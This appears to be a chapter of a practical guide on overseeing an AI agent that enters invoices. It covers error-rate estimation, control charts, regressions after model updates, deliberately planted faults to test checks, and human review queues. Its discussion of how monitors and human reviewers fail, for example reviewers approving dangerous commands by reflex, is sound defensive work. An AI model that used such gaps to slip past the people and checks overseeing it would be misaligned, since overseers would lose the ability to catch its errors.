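| Assumed specificity | Estimated error rate | Wrong records among the 960 |
|---|---|---|
| **95%** | 0.6% | 5 |
| **96%** | 1.9% | 18 |
| **97%** | 3.1% | 30 |
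| **98%** | 4.4% | 42 |
| **99%** | 5.6% | 54 |

An error of one percentage point in the assumed specificity moves the estimate by about 12 records. Sensitivity matters much less, because it applies to only 30 records while specificity applies to 930. If the company assumed a sensitivity of 70% or 90% instead of 80%, it would get 35 or 27 wrong records. At an assumed specificity of 94%, the estimate falls below zero, so the company can see that its assumptions don't fit the flags.

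Measuring specificity to within a point takes a lot of work. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs from reviews of scientific papers, after a GPT-5.4 judge had labelled each pair as similar or not. The researchers measured the judge on 164 pairs with known answers. Its specificity of 96.8% came from 91 correct labels out of 94, so one more mistake would have lowered it by about a point. They allowed for this by recalculating the result 10,000 times with randomly varied inputs and reporting the range, but they still had to assume that the judge was equally reliable on all 65,704 pairs.

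Lee and colleagues provide a formula for the uncertainty. Leaving out some small adjustments, the variance of the estimate is:

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + r² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Here n is the number of records the program examined. To measure the program, someone checked m₀ right records and m₁ wrong ones by hand. The 95% range is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

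If the company measured its program on 200 randomly chosen, hand-checked records, the estimated range for the error rate from one day of flags is 0% to 6.9%. With 1,000 hand-checked records, the range narrows to between 0.8% and 5.5%. Using 20 days of flags as well narrows it to between 1.6% and 4.6%. Running the program on more invoices after that would barely narrow the range, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 1,000 hand-checked records.

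If a clerk counts the wrong records among those 1,000, the estimated error rate is 3.1%, plus or minus 1.1 points, which is a narrower range than the correction gives. The correction can give a rough figure on days when nobody has time to check a sample, but it shouldn't replace sampling.

#### Weak checks and borrowed measurements

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking the denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, before trusting a corrected rate. This quantity, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for a check that flags right and wrong records equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error. The company's program has a J of 0.77, but Advani's best judge had a J of about 0.05 when it flagged 10% of runs. At that J, an error of one percentage point in specificity would move the estimate by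 almost 20 points.

Measuring a check on one agent and using the result for another is also risky. Fiedler had judges grade two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge had a J of 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. When Fiedler used a single measurement for both models, one comparison ranked the worse model higher with high confidence.

The invoice company could make this mistake when it changes models. Suppose the new model makes 40 wrong completions instead of 30, but they look more plausible, so the program catches only 40% of them. The program then flags about 44 records. If the company still used the old sensitivity, it would calculate an error rate of 2.1% and conclude that the new model was better, even though the true rate had risen to 4.2%.

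Another method, *prediction-powered inference*, doesn't require estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It takes the difference between the flagged rate and the true error rate in a hand-checked sample, then subtracts that difference from the flagged rate for all records. If the program flagged 5.5% of the sample but 3% of the sample was wrong, the company subtracts 2.5 points from the day's flagged rate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples this method is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction.

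But Lee and colleagues show that such methods can give biased results if the hand-checked cases differ from the live ones. A set in which half the invoices are deliberate errors is an extreme example. The Rogan-Gladen correction can use such a set, provided the program catches deliberate errors as often as real ones. The company should therefore use prediction-powered inference with a random sample of current work, and the Rogan-Gladen correction when it has to rely on deliberate errors.

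### Sampling the records that passed

The 52 flagged records go to clerks, who find the 24 wrong ones. The other 6 wrong records are among the 908 unflagged ones, and the company can learn about them only by opening some unflagged records too. If a clerk reviews 50 of these a day, a program should choose them at random after the checks have finished, because a clerk may prefer short invoices or familiar suppliers.

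With 6 errors in 908 records, a clerk needs about 151 checks on average, or three days' work, to find the first one. The clerk has an 18% chance of finding none in a five-day week, so a week with no errors found is weak evidence that the unflagged records are all correct.

Under the *rule of three*, if a sample of n records contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If the true rate is r, the chance of n clean records in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. The upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%, and solving (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 gives roughly r = 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

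After 300 clean checks, up to 1% of unflagged records could still be wrong, or about 9 a day. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the company would need 3,000 clean checks, which takes 60 days at 50 a day. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which is about side effects of medical treatments, adds that a count of zero depends on how thoroughly anyone looked. A clerk who glances at each scan for five seconds can produce a long run of clean checks without reading any of the totals.

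The company learns more from the sample by combining it with the flagged records. Over 20 days, clerks review every flag and 1,000 unflagged records, and find about 7 errors in the unflagged ones. The combined results give an overall error rate of 3.1%, plus or minus about 0.5 points. If the clerks spent the same time on records drawn at random from all 960 daily records, the margin would be about 0.7 points, and they would find only about 3 errors a day to correct, instead of 24.

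#### Giving large amounts a higher chance

In a simple random sample, a €50 invoice is as likely to be selected as a €50,000 one. This works for counting errors but not for finding the expensive ones. To find those, the company can add a second sample in which an entry's chance of selection is proportional to its amount.

Suppose the 908 unflagged entries add up to €1 million and the clerk has time for 20 extra checks. A program lists the entries, picks a random euro from the first 50,000, and selects the entries containing that euro and every 50,000th euro after it. A €50,000 entry is certain to be selected, and a €1,000 entry has a 2% chance.

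To estimate the money at risk, the company divides the amount of each error by the chance that the entry was selected for checking. If the clerk finds an invoice entered as €1,000 instead of €1,190, the €190 error counts as €9,500, because about 49 similar entries went unchecked for each one selected. The estimate will vary widely from day to day, so the company should average it over at least a month.

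This method is poor at finding amounts entered too low. If the agent enters a €50,000 invoice as €500, the entry has a 1% chance of selection instead of 100%. Where there is an order, the company can base the chances on the order value instead. It should also keep the simple random sample.

Someone should check every change to a supplier's bank details, because such a change can put a lot at stake even though it has no amount of its own.

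### Noticing that something has changed

Even if nothing changes, the company won't get exactly 52 flags every day. A *control chart* helps it tell ordinary variation from a real change. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the standard version, named after Shewhart:

1. Choose a reference period when the process seemed to work normally.
2. Calculate the average of the daily figure and its *standard deviation*, a measure of how much it varies.
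3. Set limits at the average plus and minus k standard deviations.
4. Investigate any day outside the limits.

On a daily chart, normal variation causes a false alarm about once a year with k = 3 and about once a month with k = 2, but k = 2 detects smaller changes.

The company needs one chart for failed runs and others for wrong records. Suppose a new harness cuts crashes from 40 to 20 a day but raises wrong completions from 30 to 50. A combined chart would stay at 70. Crashes and wrong records also have different causes, and whoever runs the servers should handle a jump in crashes. Yet *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) observes that few organisations have reliable ways to assess output quality in live use beyond error rates and response times.

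If the invoices fail independently, the limits work out as follows:

| Chart | Normal average | Investigate if |
|---|---|---|
| **Failed runs per day** | 40 of 1,000 | Fewer than 22 or more than 58 |
| **Flagged records per day** | 52 of 960 | Fewer than 31 or more than 72 |
| **Errors in the unflagged sample per week** | 1.7 of 250 | 6 or more |

Crashes often aren't independent, because one network fault can stop many runs at once. The company should therefore calculate the limits from the variation it observes, or it will get too many alarms. It should also check unusually low numbers. If the program flags only 10 records one day, part of it has probably stopped working.

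The second and third charts reveal different problems. If a new prompt doubles the number of wrong completions to 60 and the program catches the usual share, it flags about 75 records, just over the second chart's limit. If the program can't detect the 30 extra errors, it flags about 51, and the second chart shows nothing unusual. The unflagged sample would then contain about 2 errors a day, so the third chart would reach its limit in about three days.

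The reference period can be fixed or move forward so that the limits always reflect, say, the last 20 days. In a simulation by Helm and colleagues, the correct answers to some questions changed over time and the agents learned the new ones. A chart with a fixed reference period raised repeated false alarms, while one with a moving period mostly didn't.

The company should still prefer a fixed period for wrong records, because if the error rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point each week, a moving average rises with it and the alarm may never go off. A moving period makes more sense for figures that can change for good reasons, such as the number of steps per run.

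### When an update makes the agent worse

A new model or prompt can suddenly change the mistakes an agent makes. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists model updates among the reasons a system that tested well may not stay reliable, along with changes in users, requests and the documents it searches. Companies usually test an update before releasing it, but the tests can miss a decline that users notice.

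Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a post from April 2026, describes three changes that made its coding agent, Claude Code, worse:

| Change | In effect | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower default reasoning effort, to make replies faster** | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| **Deletion of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour** | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion on every turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive |
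| **An instruction to write shorter messages** | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell |

Anthropic had expected the first change to reduce quality slightly and judged it worthwhile, but it didn't expect the other two problems. The deletion bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce.

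Several weeks of internal testing had found no sign of harm from the instruction to write shorter messages. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to see what each did and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models.

The user reports were also hard to interpret at first, because each change affected different users at different times. The overall pattern looked like a vague, inconsistent decline, and Anthropic couldn't easily tell the complaints from normal variation. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes the prompt. It will also gradually release changes that might reduce quality, and have more of its staff use the same version as the public.

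Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September. Willison's blog post *Anthropic* quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the final record misses this kind of decline, so the invoice company should also chart how many tool errors the agent makes and recovers from per run.

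#### Testing an update before release

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends grouping test cases by risk, running each case several times, and setting a limit for each group in advance. If a new version exceeds a limit, someone reviews it before the company adopts it. Without grouping, a good overall score can hide a small rise in duplicate payments.

*RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of test cases in which the old and new versions choose a different type of outcome, such as acting or asking a person. This measure shows where to look, but it can't detect a change in content. If both versions enter an invoice but only the new one uses the pre-tax amount, the outcome type is the same, so the company still has to compare the entries with known-correct results.

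A company that compares two versions of an agent on a small test set can miss a doubling of the error rate. Suppose the old version gets 6 of 200 test invoices wrong and the new one gets 12 wrong, with 8 new mistakes and 2 old ones fixed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 11% of the time. With 1,000 invoices and the same proportions, it would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

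Releasing a new version gradually limits the harm from errors the tests miss. If the new version doubles the error rate but handles only 100 randomly chosen invoices a day, it causes about 3 extra wrong records a day instead of 30 at full release. The test runs should also resemble live ones. If every test run finishes within a minute, the tests won't show what happens to a run that waits two hours for an approval.

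#### Restarting the control charts

After an update to the agent, the company should start a new reference period for its charts, because the old limits reflect the agent's earlier behavior. Keeping those limits can cause false alarms over harmless changes, or hide an increase that would stand out against the updated agent's normal variation.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a monitor that compares an agent's reasoning with a stored pattern from approved runs. When the provider changes the model, the organisation suspends the agent, discards the pattern, builds a new one and lets the agent resume only after it passes. The framework allows no exceptions for the two riskiest groups of agents. Suspending an agent is sensible when the alternative is to let it write to a ledger without a working monitor.

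The invoice company can probably keep working if it raises the daily sample for the first 20 days, say from 50 unflagged records to 150. But it should still judge the new version against the old average, because if it switched to a new average, a worse agent's results would count as normal. It also has to measure the program's sensitivity and specificity again, since the new agent may make different mistakes.

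### What eight weeks of incidents show about checks

Wu's study of a personal-assistant agent system, in which a person caught most of the silent failures, is also a rare record of how checks perform over time. Partway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 of the 22 incidents to see whether the automated audit could have caught them beforehand. It could not have fully caught any of them, but it could have given partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem.

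The checks Wu added afterwards did better. Wu judged that they would block at least half of a repeat in 13 of the 15 cases (87%).

The study includes only failures that got past the existing checks, so any problem the audit caught in advance would not be among the 22 incidents, which makes the 0% less striking. The 87% is a judgement about the new checks, not a count of repeats they stopped. Wu and an AI assistant, Claude, ran the system, classified the incidents and wrote the reports, without an independent reviewer. The study covers one system and omits any failure still undetected when it ended.

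The details of individual failures are stronger evidence, since each shows a way in which a check can stop working without anyone noticing:

- For months, 67 checks tested nothing. The program that ran them looked for their code in one field of a settings file, but the code was in a field with another name. The program ran an empty piece of text each time, got no error and recorded a pass.
- A summary counted checks that failed but not checks that crashed, so it reported that every rule held when some hadn't run.
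- In the longest incident, backups to an external disk failed for 60 days, and the operating system also blocked several diagnostic tools. They returned nothing, and the system recorded this as normal.
- In a nine-hour outage, a filter for quiet hours held back the alarms, including one meant for emergencies. Another program logged a warning but didn't alert anyone.

### Breaking things on purpose

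A check that never raises an alarm may have had no errors to catch, or it may be broken. Suppose the company gets a duplicate invoice about once every 100 days. A working duplicate check has a 74% chance of raising no alarm for 30 days, so a month without alarms is only weak evidence that the check works. If someone enters a duplicate on purpose, the company can find out the same day, because a working check will raise an alarm.

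Wu adopted this practice for every new check and calls it *sabotage validation*. It exposed the 67 empty checks, when Wu broke a rule on purpose and the new check for it still passed. The invoice company can do the same on a copy of its systems:

1. Start with a correct record and confirm that the check passes.
2. Introduce one fault that the check should catch.
3. Run the check with the same schedule, settings and account as in live use.
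4. Confirm that the alarm reaches the person who is supposed to act on it.
5. Remove the fault and confirm that the check passes again.

The first and last steps guard against a check that always raises an alarm. The third step matters because all of Wu's 67 checks contained real code and only the program that ran them was faulty, so the code might have worked if someone had tested it by hand.

These are some faults the company could try:

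| Part to test | Deliberate fault | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| **Duplicate rule** | Enter invoice 00417 twice for the same supplier | The ledger rejects the second entry |
| **Reconciliation** | Delete one entry that appears on a supplier's statement | The invoice appears in the list of differences |
| **Crash detection** | Stop a run's harness without warning | The supervisor marks the run as crashed within a minute or so |
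| **Reporting** | Take away a check's access to the ledger | The report says that the check couldn't run |
| **Alarm delivery** | Switch off the main messaging service, then trigger an alarm | The alarm arrives by another route |

The company should repeat these tests on a schedule, such as monthly, and after any change to the ledger or the checks. Renaming a column, for example, can disable a working check.

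Planting the same kind of fault many times also gives an estimate of sensitivity. If someone changes the totals of 100 correct entries and the program flags 80, its sensitivity to changed totals is about 80%. That figure may not hold for other errors. Random changes to digits are probably easier to catch than a pre-tax amount entered as the total, because the pre-tax amount is a real number from the invoice. Where possible, the company should test with copies of errors that its clerks have found in live work.

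Wu also tried 16 ways of damaging the system, 10 taken from past incidents and 6 aimed at suspected gaps. The first attempt exposed gaps in the checks, which caught all 16 only after Wu added more. This result doesn't show whether the checks would catch other kinds of damage, and sabotage can't reveal a missing check for a problem that nobody has imagined.

To find unexpected problems, Wu relies partly on a weekly half-hour of reading the system's output as an ordinary user would, with no programming allowed. These sessions continued to turn up more problems than the automated checks did. Wu's operator may be unusually attentive, but the practice takes little enough time that others could copy it. Someone in the accounts department could spend half an hour a week reading new ledger entries next to their scans, without a checklist, and write down anything that looks odd.

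## Sending exceptions to people

An *exception* is a case that the automatic process sends to a person. On the example day, clerks must review 52 flagged records, 5 partial entries and a random sample of 50 records that passed every check. Clerks miss some errors too, probably more as the queue grows, so the company has to choose which cases are worth their time.

Most organisations that use agents already depend on people to check them. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in live or pilot use. Of the 31 respondents who answered a question about evaluation, 74% said people check the agent's output. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. These percentages are rough, because many respondents probably came from the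 researchers' own professional networks. The interviewed teams that used a model as a judge sent its low-confidence cases to experts, who also checked a random sample of the rest.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a record is wrong and L the loss if nobody corrects it. A review costs c, and reviewers catch a share r of the errors they look at. Without a review, the expected loss is pL. With a review, the company pays c and still loses L whenever the reviewer misses an error, so the expected cost is c + p(1 − r)L. The review is worth it if

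c + p(1 − r)L < pL

which simplifies to

p > c / (rL)

Suppose a review takes six minutes and costs €5, reviewers catch 80% of errors, and a wrong record costs €200 on average. Review is then worth the cost when the probability of an error is above 5 / (0.8 × 200), or 3.1%.

Of the 52 flagged records, 24 (46%) are wrong, which is far above this threshold. Reviewing a flagged record costs €5 and saves €74 on average. Only 6 of the 908 unflagged records (0.7%) are wrong, so reviewing one saves about €1. The random sample therefore costs more than it saves in corrected errors, but the company pays €250 a day for it to learn how many errors the checks miss.

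Without any checks, the company would only break even by reviewing every record. Reviewing all 960 would cost €4,800 and catch 24 of the 30 errors, and catching those is also worth €4,800. Reviewing only the 52 flagged records costs €260 and catches about 19 errors, which is worth more than €3,800.

The threshold falls as the possible loss rises:

| Case | Loss if wrong | Review if the chance of an error exceeds |
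|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary invoice** | €200 | 3.1% |
| **Invoice with a costly possible error** | €2,000 | 0.3% |
| **New bank details for a large supplier** | €50,000 | 0.01% |

An unflagged record with a 0.7% chance of being wrong is therefore worth reviewing if an error would cost more than about €950. The company can also use the threshold to judge each check separately. If fewer than 3.1% of a check's flags are real errors, the company should improve the check or stop sending its flags to clerks.

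The formula assumes that reviewers never change a correct record to a wrong one. If they did this to 1% of correct records, at the same €200 loss, the threshold would rise to 4.3%.

Two agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. The second system probably needed less review because its errors were easier to pick out. A company choosing between two agents should therefore compare how many reviews each needs, as well as how many errors each makes.

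### Holding a write or reviewing it afterwards

A person can review a write before it takes effect or afterwards. Holding the write causes a delay, which costs D. Reviewing it afterwards means undoing any errors, which costs K more than preventing them. Errors that the reviewer misses cost the same either way, so holding is better if

D < p × r × K

Suppose 1% of requests to change a supplier's bank details are wrong, and a payment to the wrong account would cost €50,000. If a reviewer catches 80% of errors, holding these requests for review makes sense as long as the delay costs less than €400 per request. For a flagged invoice that costs €5 to reverse, the limit is less than €2.

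| | Delay costs little | Delay costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to undo** | Write now and review within days, as with an ordinary invoice entry | Write now and review the same day, as with a credit note that a customer is waiting for |
| **Hard to undo** | Hold until someone approves, as with new bank details | Hold and call the person on duty, as with a payment that a supplier needs today |

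The company can often make a write easier to undo. If the ledger accepts a flagged invoice but blocks its payment, the accounts show the debt straight away and no money leaves until a clerk decides whether to pay it. For the 28 correct records among the 52 flagged, the review then takes up a day or two of a payment period that usually lasts weeks.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that agents must be able to pause before consequential actions, show a person structured information, and resume only after an explicit, recorded decision. It also describes two forms of approval in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. The first asks the person to confirm the proposed action, and the second also lets them change the details or add information before it goes ahead. The invoice company needs the second form, because a clerk who can only accept or reject an entry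 has to start a new run to fix one wrong digit.

An approval should cover only the exact values the clerk saw. If the request or the ledger row changes after the approval but before the write, the gateway program should cancel the approval and ask again. Otherwise, a clerk might approve a change to one bank account on Monday and the agent might write a different one on Tuesday.

### Queues, owners and deadlines

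Accounts clerks and engineers need separate queues because clerks can't fix a container that runs out of memory, and most engineers can't tell which amount on an invoice is the total.

| Queue | Cases a day | Who decides | Deadline | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Partial entries** | 5 | Senior clerk | Same day | Payment stays blocked and the head of accounts takes over |
| **Flagged records** | 52 | Clerks | Two working days | Payment stays blocked and a named deputy takes over |
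| **Random sample** | 50 | Clerks | One week | The head of accounts gets a list of the unchecked records |
| **Failed runs** | 40, grouped by cause | Engineers | Next day, or one hour if there are more than 58 | The engineer on call takes over |

The three clerks' queues contain 107 cases, which take almost 11 hours at six minutes each. The checks also cover the 10 complete records from crashed runs and the 25 retried invoices, which usually add one or two flags a day.

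Engineers should get one case per cause, not one per run. If a network fault stopped 30 runs, 30 separate cases would make the other 10 crashed runs harder to find. The 5 runs that left partial entries appear in both queues so that a clerk can repair the ledger while an engineer finds out why the runs crashed.

Each case needs a named owner, because people who share an inbox can each assume that someone else is dealing with it. The system should never treat silence as approval, but if an invoice stays blocked, the supplier may charge a late fee or stop deliveries. An unanswered case therefore has to move to another person after its deadline.

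#### When the queue overflows

Suppose a bad update makes 30% of the agent's records wrong, so the checks flag about 250 in a day. A clerk can review about 72 records in a day, so two clerks would be about 100 records behind by evening, and another 250 flags would arrive the next day.

The company should decide in advance what happens when the number of flags passes the control chart's limit of 72. The harness could stop starting new runs, and the ledger could block payment of everything the agent entered since the last normal day. Someone should then check 10 or 20 of the flagged records for a shared cause before anyone works through the rest. For example, if a new prompt has made the agent enter pre-tax amounts, finding that out is more useful than correcting 20 invoices.

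For a smaller backlog, the program can sort cases by expected loss, p × L. A record with a 10% chance of a €5,000 loss (€500) comes before one with a 46% chance of a €200 loss (€92). The random sample always comes last by this measure, so the company should reserve time for at least a few sampled records every day. Otherwise, it would stop measuring missed errors when they were most likely to be increasing.

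### What each case should show

A clerk who has to open four programs to understand a case will probably skip one of them. The case should therefore bring the evidence together. If the agent entered scan 48213, the invoice for office chairs, as €1,000, the clerk would need the following:

| Information | Scan 48213 |
|---|---|
| **Source document** | The scan, open at the page with the total |
| **Values before the run** | No entry for this invoice |
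| **Values the agent entered** | Supplier 204, invoice 00417, total €1,000.00, no tax |
| **Check that failed** | The lines and tax on the scan add up to €1,190.00 |
| **Already written or sent** | One ledger entry; payment blocked; no email to the supplier |

For a held write, the case should show the current and proposed values side by side, such as the old and new bank account numbers. For a partial entry, it should show the saved requests and which of them reached the ledger.

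Showing the clerk more of the agent's work may not help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies on how people check an agent's work. Participants who were shown a long list of steps and summaries missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. A company testing a new review screen should therefore measure how many planted errors clerks find, not whether they like the screen.

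How reviewers check also matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a controlled study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They missed silent defects but were still confident, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a specific fault. For an invoice, a generic check would be glancing at the scan and the entry to see that they look alike.

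The company could instead have the clerk type the total and the tax from the scan before the screen shows the agent's values and the failed check. This takes a few seconds and is the same precaution used for known-correct results. Nobody seems to have tested it on agents' invoice entries, so the company should try it on planted errors first. The screen should also leave out the agent's closing message and link to the full transcript instead of displaying it.

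### How often reviewers miss errors

People miss more errors when errors are rare. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found the same effect in searches for letters, road hazards, skin lesions and signs of cancer in breast scans. Training doesn't remove the effect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) cite studies that found it among radiologists and airport security staff.

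This matters most for the random sample. Errors make up 46% of the flagged records but only 0.7% of the unflagged ones, so a clerk who spends an hour on the sample alone will probably find no errors and may stop expecting any. If the program mixes the 50 sampled records with the 52 flagged ones and hides which are which until the clerk has read the total, the clerk works through a single queue in which about 24% of the records are wrong. The size of the effect may differ here, because comparing a scan with a ledger entry is a different task from finding a target in an image.

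Missed errors also make the company's measured error rate too low. If clerks catch only 80% of the errors in the flagged records and the sample, they will measure a rate of 2.5% instead of 3.1%. The company can correct for this by dividing by 0.8, but only if it has measured what share of errors its clerks catch.

#### Trust in the machine and approval habits

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two further problems. With *automation bias*, reviewers trust automated output too much and stop forming their own view of the task. With *decision fatigue*, they get so many approval requests that they approve by reflex. Over time, reviewers may also lose the skills to judge the work. A clerk who hasn't entered an invoice for two years may no longer know which suppliers print the pre-tax amount in large type.

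Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the coding agent's requests to run a command or take a similar step, but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. Most of the requests were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. However, they may pay more attention to one decision about a whole task than to dozens of small ones.

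Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

The experiment probably understates how careful people are at work, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also used the results to justify making the classifier the default in its own product. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline during a session, since the stakes stayed the same throughout. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. If the company's clerks caught only 13.6% of errors, the review threshold would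 rise from 3.1% to 18%. Flagged records would still be worth reviewing, but many less suspicious ones would not.

Sending more cases to people can therefore make review worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who carefully reads each of five requests with one who approves a malicious action after hundreds of harmless ones. The paper's results come from modelling, not from tests on people. Suppose the invoice company adds 200 unflagged records to the daily queue, of which about one is wrong, and the share of errors the clerks catch falls from 80% to 60%. They would catch about 15 errors a day instead of 19.

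There is little evidence on reviewers of business records in particular. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on human oversight is conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial tasks. A company therefore has to measure what share of errors its own clerks catch.

### Seeded cases and second reviews

The company can measure the catch rate by placing seeded cases in the review queue, this time to test the clerks rather than the agent. Airports test their screeners in a similar way. Becker and colleagues describe a system that projects images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real bags. A screener who detects one learns at once that it was a test, and a screener whose monthly score falls below a set standard has to retrain.

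Seeded cases can also make people better at finding rare errors. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes. In the ordinary condition, 10% of 250 images contained a T. In the test condition, the students also saw 50 extra images, with feedback after each answer. Half the students saw the extra images spread through the session, and every one contained a T. The others saw them in one block in the middle, and half of the images contained a T. Both versions increased the share of Ts that students found in the 250 ordinary images, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

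The later experiments show the limits of this method. When students had to find two different letters, they improved more at finding the one that appeared more often in the extra images. Eye tracking showed that their eyes went more readily to shapes that resembled the frequent target, but they didn't inspect more of each image. The benefit seemed to come from believing that targets were common, not from the feedback. For invoices, this suggests that seeding swapped digits won't help clerks notice changed bank details, so the seeded errors should include both.

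Several simpler remedies have failed. According to Becker and colleagues, neither making people wait before answering nor showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at solved the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies and only one helped. That remedy, inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also increased false alarms.

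*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested whether seeded cases work better than a second reader. In one condition, two people independently searched each image, 4% of which contained a target, and a third person settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image, but extra images with targets raised the share to 44%. The first readers did about the same amount of work in both conditions. The seeded cases led people to find more targets but also to report more that weren't there. Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that people had become better at distinguishing targets from non-targets, and recommended against a clinical trial.

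More false alarms are a serious problem in cancer screening because they frighten healthy people. At the invoice company, a false alarm takes up a few minutes of another clerk's time, while a missed error costs €200. Seeded cases may therefore suit invoices better than breast scans.

The company could add 5 seeded cases a day. After 20 days, if the clerks have caught 80 of the 100 errors, their catch rate is 80%, give or take 8 percentage points. Some seeded cases should instead be correct records with a false warning, to measure how often clerks change a correct amount because a check flagged it. Clerks should know that the queue contains seeded cases, as the participants in Chen and Howe's experiment did, and any changes they make to these cases must stay out of the real ledger. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also suggests moving people between tasks, including versions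 of the tasks done without AI. Clerks who spend part of each week entering invoices themselves would keep that skill and could supply new known-correct results.

#### A second review without the first verdict

In a *blind second review*, another clerk examines the same case without knowing what the first one decided. If each clerk independently missed 20% of errors, only 4% would get past both. In practice more probably do, because a misleading invoice is likely to mislead both clerks. Chen and Howe cite an experiment in which a second searcher tended to miss the same targets as the first, and Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on double reading as mixed.

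Even so, a second review makes sense for flagged records that the first clerk approved. The first clerk catches about 19 of the 24 wrong ones and approves the other 5 along with the 28 correct ones. About 15% of the approved records are therefore still wrong, well above the 3.1% threshold. Even if the second clerk caught only a fifth of these errors, the threshold would rise to 12.5%, still below 15%. The program should also send the second clerk a few records that the first clerk corrected, showing the agent's original values. Otherwise, the second clerk would know that a colleague had approved everything in the queue.

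The seeded cases and about 33 second reviews raise the daily total from 107 to about 145, slightly more than two clerks can handle at 72 cases each. The company would therefore need a third person for part of the day. Without spare time, the clerks would never clear a backlog from one bad day.

### Correcting a wrong record

Once a clerk has confirmed that the total for scan 48213 should be €1,190, the company does the following:

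1. It checks whether anyone has already paid the invoice or used the entry in a report or tax return.
2. In one transaction, it adds a reversing entry for €1,000 and a new entry for €1,190. Both refer to the original entry and include the clerk's name, the time and the reason.
3. It reads the ledger back to confirm that exactly one entry for the invoice is still in force.
4. It notifies every system that copied the wrong amount and confirms that each has updated its copy.
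5. It searches for other records with the same cause.
6. It adds the scan and the correct entry to the known-correct set.

With a reversing entry, anyone can find out what the ledger contained on any date. Overwriting €1,000 with €1,190 would be quicker, but yesterday's reports would no longer match the ledger and nobody could see why. If the company has already paid €1,000, it must apply that payment to the new entry so that only €190 remains due.

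The ledger's protections against duplicates have to allow for corrections. A rule allowing only one entry per supplier and invoice number would reject the new entry for invoice 00417, so the rule should ignore reversed entries. The correction's idempotency key could be "scan 48213, correction 1".

The search for related errors often finds more than the original check did. If the agent mistook the pre-tax amount for the total on one invoice from supplier 204, it may have done so on others with the same layout. Suppose the run log lists 14 other invoices from that supplier since the last change to the prompt. After one confirmed error, each of them probably has a much higher chance of being wrong than 3.1%, so a clerk should review all 14, at a cost of €70, even though no check flagged them. If the same mistake turns up with several suppliers, an engineer should change the instructions or the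 tool that reads the scans, and the company should consider stopping the agent until the change is made.

### Who is answerable

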